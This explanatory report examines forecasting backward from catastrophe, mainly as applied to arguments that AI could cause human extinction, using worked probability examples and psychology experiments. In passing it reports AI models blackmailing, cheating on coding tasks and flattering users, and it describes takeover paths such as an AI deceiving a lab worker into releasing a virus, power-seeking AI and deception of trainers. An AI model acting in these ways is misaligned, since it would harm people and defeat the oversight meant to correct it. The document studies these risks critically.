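# Working backward from catastrophe as a forecasting method, and the objection that it lacks evidence

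## What it means to forecast backward from a catastrophe

Forecasting backward from a catastrophe means starting with the disaster and then looking for a series of events that could lead to it from the present. Engineers do this for reactors, regulators do it for banks, and researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) do it to describe how the technology could kill everyone. Critics object that someone who starts with a disaster can nearly always find some series of events that leads to it, so finding one is poor evidence that the disaster is likely.

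The *endpoint* is the catastrophic outcome that a scenario ends in, such as a reactor meltdown or human extinction. The *path* is the series of steps from the present to the endpoint. *Backward construction* means fixing the endpoint first and then searching for steps that would produce it. *Forward construction* means starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. Hughes notes that energy analysts commonly use "scenario" in its dictionary sense of an imagined sequence of events. That sense covers paths built either way.

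### A bridge collapse, built both ways

An engineer forecasting backward from the collapse of a road bridge starts by assuming the deck has fallen into the river and asks what could have caused it. One possibility is that a pier gave way, which can happen when floodwater scours the riverbed from around its foundations. Scour can get that far unnoticed if the town skips the underwater inspection, as towns do when they are short of money, and this one is. In chronological order, the engineer's path to the collapse sounds almost inevitable: a budget cut, a missed inspection, a hollowed-out riverbed, a flood, and a collapse.

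Working forward, the same engineer starts from the same town and budget and asks what would happen next. The council probably postpones the inspection by a year. When the divers do go down, they probably find some scour, and a contractor tips rock around the pier. If a flood comes first, the highways department may close the bridge as a precaution. Most possible sequences of events end in a repair, a weight limit or a replacement, but a few end with the bridge collapsing.

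Every step in the backward version can happen, but the engineer kept those branches because they led to a collapse. She dropped the divers and the rock without ever judging them unlikely. When she worked forward, she instead chose what she thought most probable at each fork. However, someone who always picks the most likely continuation will almost never arrive at a rare disaster, and bridges do sometimes fall. Some futures researchers therefore work in both directions. Hines describes a project whose team started from scenarios for 2090, worked back to 2060 and then to 2035, and afterwards forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 to compare the results for plausibility.

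### Kahn's wars and Robinson's energy plans

Scenario planning is usually credited to Herman Kahn, according to SRI's *Scenario planning*. Kahn was a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American defence establishment. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he took a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as given and asked how it might go. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes the result as a series of hypothetical wars, with assessments of casualties and accounts of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

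Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, and its *The Use of Scenarios* recommends more than picking a disaster and explaining it. To seem plausible, a scenario has to start from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it have to behave roughly as analysts expect decision-makers to behave. But scenario writers should not limit themselves to the most probable events, since many real sequences of events seem plausible now only because they occurred. This is probably the best argument for taking strange paths seriously. However, if plausibility is a poor guide to what will happen, we also shouldn't assign a story a high probability just because it is smooth and believable.

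Writing from inside RAND, DeWeerd (1973) found in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* that the main deficiency of scenarios in defence research was that authors usually wrote them for a specific crisis or war chosen by the user. He argued that scenarios should first be given a solid context, meaning the overall background against which a political or military problem arises.

*Backcasting*, the best-documented form of working backward, is a planning method that starts from a chosen, usually desirable, future and works back to the actions needed to reach it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the term "energy backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), in which the analyst sets policy goals and then determines how to meet them. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, trace the idea to the "backwards-looking-analysis" that Amory Lovins used in the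 1970s to work out alternative energy policies, and Robinson credited Lovins. In *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990), Robinson proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years.

The procedure has six steps, in which the analyst determines the objectives; turns them into goals, constraints and targets; describes the present system; specifies the exogenous variables (the conditions taken as given); constructs the scenarios; and works out their impacts. Robinson intended the method to determine whether a desirable future is physically feasible and what policies would be required to reach it. In the passage that The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) reproduces, he called it "explicitly normative" and made clear that he was not concerned with likelihood.

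In a numerical example, Damsø and colleagues took as their endpoint a Danish region, Zealand, running entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. They mapped the region's energy system as it stood in 2008 and projected that, without restraint, demand would grow from 96 petajoules a year to 187. Savings and efficiency measures could bring the 2050 figure down to 75. They estimated the region's available renewable resources at 129 petajoules, which would cover demand with the savings, even allowing for some conversion losses, but fall far short without them. A planner learns from this that the endpoint is feasible but depends on the savings. The calculation gives no probability that Zealand will get there, and Damsø and colleagues did not claim one.

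Kok (2011) observes that backcasting scenarios can begin from disagreeable, pessimistic futures as well as from preferable ones. But the inference changes when the endpoint is a disaster. Finding a path to renewable energy makes that outcome more likely, because the planners who find it mean to follow it. Hardly anyone means to follow a path to catastrophe, and many people who hear of one will try to block it.

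Other fields also work backward from failure. A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from a failure and breaks it down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. In a *reverse stress test*, a bank assumes that it has failed and looks for conditions that would cause this. In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why.

### Four uses of a backward path

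People put backward paths to four uses, and the complaint about fixed endings does not damage them equally.

The most modest aim is to show that an outcome is possible. One workable path is enough, even if the engineer picked her steps to reach the river, provided that each step could happen and could follow from the one before.

A list of the ways something could fail should be as complete as possible. An engineer assessing a bridge lists scour, corrosion, overloaded lorries and drifting barges, because missing a real danger could lead to a collapse, and it takes little attention to consider an implausible one. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, reviews a similar list for AI that sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It adds that some entries on such lists, such as a massive cyberattack, would be terrible but would not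 directly threaten humanity's future. A path can therefore be sound and still not lead to the catastrophe it was supposed to reach.

Planning defences means finding a step on the path that is cheap to block. In the engineer's case, a sonar gauge on the pier would block a step in the middle. She needs only a rough idea of the odds to decide whether the gauge is worth its price, but the objection that the method lacks evidence does apply to that estimate.

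Estimating a probability is much harder. The engineer would need the chance of each step given the steps before it, and of every other way the bridge could end up in the river. Working backward supplies neither, because she chose steps that led to the collapse without considering how likely they were. For a bridge, she can instead look up the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. A forecaster of AI catastrophe mostly can't, because, as Convergence Analysis points out, nobody can count how many times humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI and how many times it has failed to. The objection is strongest here, where forecasters are most tempted to substitute a good path for the missing base rate. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, partly because they help to identify which questions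 are worth forecasting.

### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached the general press in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next ten years at more than 10%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two statements into a chance of more than 10% by 2030, a much shorter deadline than Hubinger's.

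Coxon had described an endpoint, in which AI kills everyone, and some of the first steps toward it. According to Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026), a Hungarian news report, he expected systems that could hack everything and acquire real power and resources. He had not explained how they would get from acquiring resources to killing everyone, and he knew it. Later that month he wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quotes him as saying, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

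In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, CNN reporter Brown (2026) asked how exactly software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. The question was fair, but it fixes the endpoint and leaves only the path to be explained, so anyone who answers it has to reason backward, even if they would not have chosen to. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered it. In the version of the story carried by Scripps News, he noted that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, and said that it was "very easy for me to imagine" a much smarter and more strategic system tricking a human into building and releasing a deadly virus.

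Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wanted falsifiable claims instead. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said. She could examine a definite path when someone proposed one. When it was suggested that AI might commandeer nuclear weapons, she replied that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises a ranking of doomsday scenarios by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who used the same worm to argue that such isolation is not foolproof. Both are right, since Stuxnet is good evidence that getting into an isolated facility is possible but hard, though neither point establishes how probable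 it is.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to describe a specific scenario. He considers the details irrelevant because an AI that improved itself without human help would find methods humans cannot imagine. He instead reasons forward: if escaped AIs have goals that more computers would serve, and if they do not care about people, then by default they will transform the world into one in which people cannot survive. Showing that someone reverse-engineered a story does not refute this argument, since it does not depend on any particular story. But Walsh calls the unknowable threat the hardest scenario to argue against, and Khlaaf's complaint was about claims that nobody can argue against in detail.

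Other critics questioned the industry's motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the labs recruit. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accused the industry of setting the terms of the debate. They may be right, but a story that helps with recruitment can still be true, and these criticisms don't change how likely a catastrophe is.

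The strongest form of the objection assumes nothing about motives. If a reporter asks an imaginative researcher how AI could cause extinction, the researcher will come up with much the same story, such as a duped laboratory worker and an engineered virus, whether extinction is very likely or very unlikely. If the story is the same either way, hearing it gives a listener no reason to think extinction is likely rather than unlikely. Extra detail may impress her without informing her, and if the researcher withholds the detail, she has nothing to check. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* concludes that threat modelling explores what could happen, and that an analyst must then examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

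### Three charges

This objection bundles together three charges, and different evidence bears on each.

DeWeerd's old complaint is that the steps are chosen to fit the ending, and authors who write about AI have many possible steps to choose from. Convergence Analysis describes one study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. An author who needs a route to extinction can search through these and publish only one that ends there. The objection would be weaker if people who started from the present, with no ending in mind, kept reaching the same outcome, or if the failures that backward methods had listed in other fields were the ones that later happened.

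Larsen's remark about how easily he could imagine the virus path describes only his imagination, though he may well be right about the virus. The worry is that he, his readers or both will treat the ease of picturing an event as a measure of its probability. Experimenters can test whether people do this by asking them to imagine or explain an outcome and then to say how likely it is.

*The steps lack data.* Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are "handwaving", and that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. In this report's terms, he wanted *grounded* steps, meaning steps whose probability or feasibility rests on data, a test or a known physical limit rather than on the author's judgment alone. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the wide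 spread of published forecasts is a sign that the forecasters are clueless.

A forecast can start from an extreme outcome and still be grounded. In 1942, Homeland Security Newswire recounts, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. That path to catastrophe had one decisive step, which known physics covered. Larsen's has at least four: an AI has to deceive someone, and the virus then has to work as designed, survive manufacture and spread. Xing particularly doubted the middle steps, which require the right temperature, order of assembly and surroundings.

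## What a path to catastrophe can and cannot prove

To put a probability on her path to the fallen bridge, the engineer has to multiply the *conditional probabilities* of its steps, meaning the probability of each step given the ones before it. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it extends to any number of steps. Mathematicians call it the chain rule.

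Suppose she gives a 0.8 chance that the town skips the inspection. If it does, she gives 0.5 to the river hollowing out the bed under a pier, then 0.4 to nobody noticing by some other means, 0.5 to a large flood arriving before the next inspection, and 0.25 to the pier giving way before anyone closes the bridge. These invented numbers all sound plausible, and they multiply to 2%. A slightly gloomier colleague picks 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 and gets 13%. Neither could easily show that the other was wrong about any single step, yet their answers differ more than sixfold.

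The 2% covers only one path. The probability of the endpoint is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, provided no future is counted twice. The engineer can avoid double counting by sorting collapses by what brings the deck down first, such as scour, a drifting barge or corrosion. If the other causes add three percentage points, the bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing. Adding detail to a path cannot raise its probability, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

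### Reading a probability backward

Someone who starts from collapsed bridges learns what tends to come before a collapse. Suppose that 1% of bridges eventually collapse, and that 90% of those had missed an inspection. A town that has just missed one might panic on hearing this. But suppose that 30% of the bridges that never collapse had missed an inspection too. Out of 10,000 bridges, 100 collapse, and 90 of those missed an inspection. Of the 9,900 that stand, 2,970 missed one. So 3,060 bridges missed an inspection and 90 of them collapsed, which is about 2.9%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

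P(collapse given missed inspection) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.029

The missed inspection nearly triples the risk, but the risk is still small. If only 1% of the sound bridges had missed an inspection, the risk would be 48%. A step is therefore a good warning sign if it is rare in the futures that turn out fine, but working backward from catastrophe doesn't require an author to look at those futures. For example, companies give AI systems more and more autonomy in nearly every story in which AI kills everyone, but also in most futures in which AI does a lot of useful work and kills nobody.

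The same rule applies to finding a path. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that extinction from AI is a serious danger and a 90% chance that the danger is negligible. She asks an imaginative researcher for a path. The researcher would come up with one 99% of the time if the danger were serious and, say, 95% of the time if it were negligible. Hearing the path should raise her estimate that the danger is serious from 10% to 10.4%.

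If the researcher had searched and found nothing, she should have lowered her estimate to about 2%. She learns much more from a failed search, such as the one by the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, than from a successful one.

A successful search for a path to catastrophe is more informative if the author followed rules that could have made it fail. Suppose the author may use only steps that someone has already demonstrated, and that a search under this rule would succeed 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were negligible. Finding a path should then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to 40%. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows how often such searches would succeed in practice. But the selection problem is clearly less serious when the author has less freedom to choose steps.

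### Mechanize's complaint

Nate Soares mostly avoids the selection problem by arguing from a theory of what AI systems will want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to the theory itself. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is probably the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world.

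Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter meant to establish this contains a dialogue between two aliens and a series of vignettes about a fictional AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and call one that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof.

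The book's online appendix does offer evidence. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are recognisably human, so the list fits a theory of human drives better.

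Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object that this is like suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office, since the same reasoning could explain away any kindness.

Bayes' rule supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a friendly manner is weak evidence about an AI's goals if training would produce it whatever the goals were. But it also implies that if seeing blackmail raises the probability of their theory, looking for blackmail and not finding it must lower that probability, at least a little. They should therefore name an observation of today's systems that would make them less worried. Barnett and colleagues should likewise say what would count against their theory of "human drives", because people have done so many bad things that the theory can accommodate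 nearly any misbehaviour by an AI.

When the essay by Barnett and colleagues was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that logical and structural arguments are legitimate evidence, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader argued that if a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, we have reason to worry that a future AI will too, and added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. I think this is a fair defence of taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that an AI is highly likely to use such a strategy.

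Another reader thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous even without alien goals.

A third reply concerned evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that the goals of trained AIs will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues respond that evolution can act only on genes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, directly adjusts every connection in the network and so gives developers much finer control. The forum reader pointed out that developers adjust those connections only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to adjust every connection helps little if you don't know what to change, so the comparison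 with evolution still holds, though it is only an analogy and can't provide a number.

A reader in the discussion cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. The reader argued that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit their rewards, since the field already knew this. That seems right, but the experiment is also decades-old evidence for one step in many AI scenarios, in which a system pursues what its trainers rewarded instead of what they wanted.

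The essay observes that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay line by line, replied that no known AI could survive without humans, so even a system with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect to see no such plots, and their absence should change the estimate very little.

S.K. was less convincing on whether developers can fix problems as they arise. Barnett and colleagues say they can, because AI will spend a long period able to resist control in some circumstances but unable to take over the world, much like Microsoft today. S.K. countered with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which developers improve one version after another and still miss the danger. The scenario shows how gradual improvement could fail, but because it is constructed, it can't show how often that would happen.

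### Losing at chess

When asked exactly how AI would win, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an endpoint can be easier to forecast than the path to it. A novice playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but she can still predict that she will lose.

The probability of an endpoint is the sum of the probabilities of the vast number of possible games that lead to it, so it can be close to 100% even though each game is extremely unlikely. But the novice doesn't need to know the path because her confidence comes from a base rate, based on the enormous number of games that stronger players have won against weaker ones. Under the Elo system that chess federations use to rate players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

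Applying the chess analogy to AI first requires evidence that AI and humans would be opponents. The rules of chess guarantee that the players want opposite things, but Mechanize and its critics disagree about whether an AI's goals would conflict with human survival.

One would also need to know the starting position. A human who played Stockfish with its queen removed won by trading off pieces. He began with 39 points of material against 30, and trading all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a larger advantage in proportion. When he removed the program's two bishops instead of its queen, he lost the first game and won the second. Enough material can make up for a huge difference in skill, and humans would begin a conflict with AI holding the power stations, factories and armies. How long they kept that advantage would depend on how much control they had already given to AI.

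How much the contest rewards skill also matters. In the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one objection is that people act in the real world under great uncertainty, so greater intelligence may help only on average and over a long time. A much smarter person would hardly do better than a meteorologist at predicting the weather on a given day next year. A struggle for control of the world might be similarly hard to predict, though a smarter player could look for moves that depend less on luck.

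The chess analogy does help Yudkowsky and Soares answer sceptics who point to tasks that AI systems still fail. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that the program wrongly evaluates as winning. Stockfish still easily beats human players, so an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to defeat them.

The analogy lacks a record of comparable contests. A reader of the Mechanize essay suggested as a precedent the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which overwhelmed other species after a modest gain in intelligence. This is sobering, but it is one case, and the other species had not built their rival or had any chance to test it first.

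### When multiplication understates the risk

The mistakes described so far mostly make a catastrophe look too likely, but multiplying the probabilities of its steps can also make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets implied about 75%.

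In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to describe three errors. The most important is failing to condition properly. Someone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine that Trump has already won the first four, and it's hard to be as surprised by an imagined victory as by a real one. The bridge engineer could make the same mistake. If the town has skipped the inspection and nobody has noticed the scour, she has learned that this town doesn't look after its bridge, so she should lower her estimate of the chance that someone will close it in time. Raising the probability of her last step, that nobody closes it in time, from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the path's probability to 4%.

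People also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%, but many people would feel overconfident assigning 95% to every stage.

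Yudkowsky recommended giving up the method, and he called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He accepted that the three errors occur and that conditioning on several imagined successes is hard. But he had explained in a footnote that his own probabilities were conditional, and he knew of no serious alternative route to revival. He also noted that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. He argued that two alleged failures are too few to show that the method usually fails.

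Kaufman has the stronger argument. The chain rule is true, and the errors Yudkowsky describes are in the numbers people put into it. Those errors are common enough to make a small product suspect, particularly when the person who chose the stages wanted a small answer.

Someone who wants a large answer can do the opposite by listing many separate routes to catastrophe and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Twenty mutually exclusive routes at 1% each add up to 20%, but if the right figure for each were 0.1%, the total would be 2%. Most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and 0.1%, so a claim that there are "many ways it could happen" needs as much scrutiny as a long chain of stages.

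### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to apply the chain rule to AI catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first made public in 2021. He asked whether AI systems that seek power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
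- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, would double the product.

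Carlsmith's list begins with a catastrophe in mind, but it is much more useful than a story because a critic can see that the third and fifth premises affect the estimate most and argue about those. He is still open to Yudkowsky's complaint, since four of his six numbers lie between 40% and 65%, the range people tend to choose when they're unsure. The estimate covers only power-seeking AI, so the risk of a terrorist using AI to make a virus would add to it. The numbers are his own judgment, and multiplying them doesn't make them better grounded.

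### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from survival instead of catastrophe and identify four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures.

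They work through several imaginary forecasters, whose chances of success for each safeguard appear below.

| Forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
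| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's estimate of that is only about three times the pessimist's. Their hesitant pessimist gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they report a chance of destruction between 24% and 81%, though the lower figure should be 32%.

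Neither slip affects their main argument that a low estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must still believe that, if it does, there is at least a 75% chance that safe goals or oversight will prevent destruction. Otherwise, the overall risk is above 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think each safeguard faces serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.

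Cappelen and colleagues hope this will shift the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the danger. It does expose assumptions that sceptics rarely state, but the choice of endpoint affects the estimate here too. An author who lists only four ways to survive may have missed others, and each omission raises the estimated chance of doom. If there were eight ways, each with a 50% chance of working, the moderate optimist's estimate of doom would fall from 6.25% to 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they could add a category for other survival stories, but they leave that to the reader.

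Their figures are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction. They deliberately don't examine how AI would destroy humanity, so their calculation doesn't help determine whether the virus in Larsen's story would work.

### The steps nobody writes down

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in arguments about AI catastrophe. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals, found 233 entries, and read the 81 papers that remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant work. Many of these papers defined AI by comparing it with humans and treated its progress as a contest between the two. A considerable proportion brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often assuming, without explaining how, that machines would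 acquire them. Some predicted that AI would escape control suddenly, and many included calculations of probabilities and dates.

Almost none of the papers discussed the material and political conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and the companies that own them. An exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that resource constraints and the laws of physics will limit AI progress. Bareis and colleagues suggest that readers check whether any catastrophe argument includes such conditions, what growth in capabilities it relies on, and whether the people making it have a financial or political interest in its conclusion. They also warn that numbers make a speculative forecast look more objective than it is.

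When applying the chain rule, an author who leaves out a necessary condition in effect assigns it a probability of 100%. If a path needs a supply of chips that has a 70% chance of being available, and the author's other estimates assume that supply, the correct probability is 70% of the published figure. Some omissions instead make the estimate too low. For example, a race between governments could make each step more likely, and an author who ignores politics will miss that.

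The review has its own limits. Bareis and colleagues openly criticize the literature they describe, and sorting papers by their hidden assumptions takes a good deal of interpretation. They also left out books, blogs and other work outside the indexed journals, where much of the debate takes place. Their finding that most authors ignore chips and politics is a good reason to check a scenario for missing steps, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how probable those steps are.

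## What experiments show about imagining and explaining an outcome

Carlsmith used his own judgment for every number in his list, and so did the engineer for her bridge. If working on a story about a disaster changes how likely the disaster feels, each of those numbers is suspect. Psychologists have tested for this effect since the 1970s by asking people to imagine, explain or read about a future event and then judge how likely it is.

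### Imagining an election and an illness

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning. The instruction gave them no news about the campaign, so it should not have affected their forecasts.

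Earlier experimenters had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, apparently because people come up with causes for it. Carroll suspected that an event might seem more likely simply because it is easy to imagine. People who judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind are using what psychologists call the availability heuristic. Other researchers later found that people who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease then thought it more likely to happen to them. Imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect. Someone who spends months writing a path to human extinction has imagined it far more often than any student in these experiments imagined an event.

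Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985 the psychologist Steven Sherman and three colleagues had students imagine catching a disease. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read the same description, those who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the inflamed liver thought they were less likely to.

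Given this result, readers may overrate Larsen's virus path because it is easy to picture. They may also underrate the danger from AI if they try and fail to picture the methods Soares has in mind.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

A scenario usually gives readers much more to picture than an outcome. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would completely suspend relations in 1983.

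The second group's average was more than three times the first's, even though every future with both an invasion and a break in relations includes a break in relations. Rating P(A and B) higher than P(B) is always a mistake, known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

The forecasters made a similar mistake about oil, and 245 students at the University of British Columbia made one about a flood. The averages below are geometric means, which are less sensitive than ordinary averages to a few very high answers.

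| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The shorter version of the flood question covered even more possible floods than the table suggests. Students who saw it could count a flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, while the others could count only a flood that followed a Californian earthquake.

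The forecasters have a reasonable defence. Each answered only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland, and then read about an invasion, learned of a way relations could break down, and might sensibly give a break a higher probability than a colleague who never thought of it. In that case the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the scenario partly corrected a failure of imagination.

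This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain how students bet on a die in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and would be rolled 20 times. Each of the 260 students could win $25 by choosing a sequence that then turned up on successive rolls. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could turn up only if the first did too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, even though it was less likely to win. The extra green gave them no new information about the die, but it made the sequence look more typical by bringing the proportion of greens closer to what one would expect from a mostly green die.

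When the experimenters showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument.

### Why causes make a story convincing

A path to catastrophe is persuasive largely because each step seems to bring about the next. Tversky and Kahneman isolated this effect by asking 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When they changed the man over 55 to a different, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29%. The question had as many parts as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

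Adding a motive can also make an outcome seem more likely. Another group of students read about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by how likely they seemed. Some students' lists included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked this above his being a drug addict. For other students, the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction.

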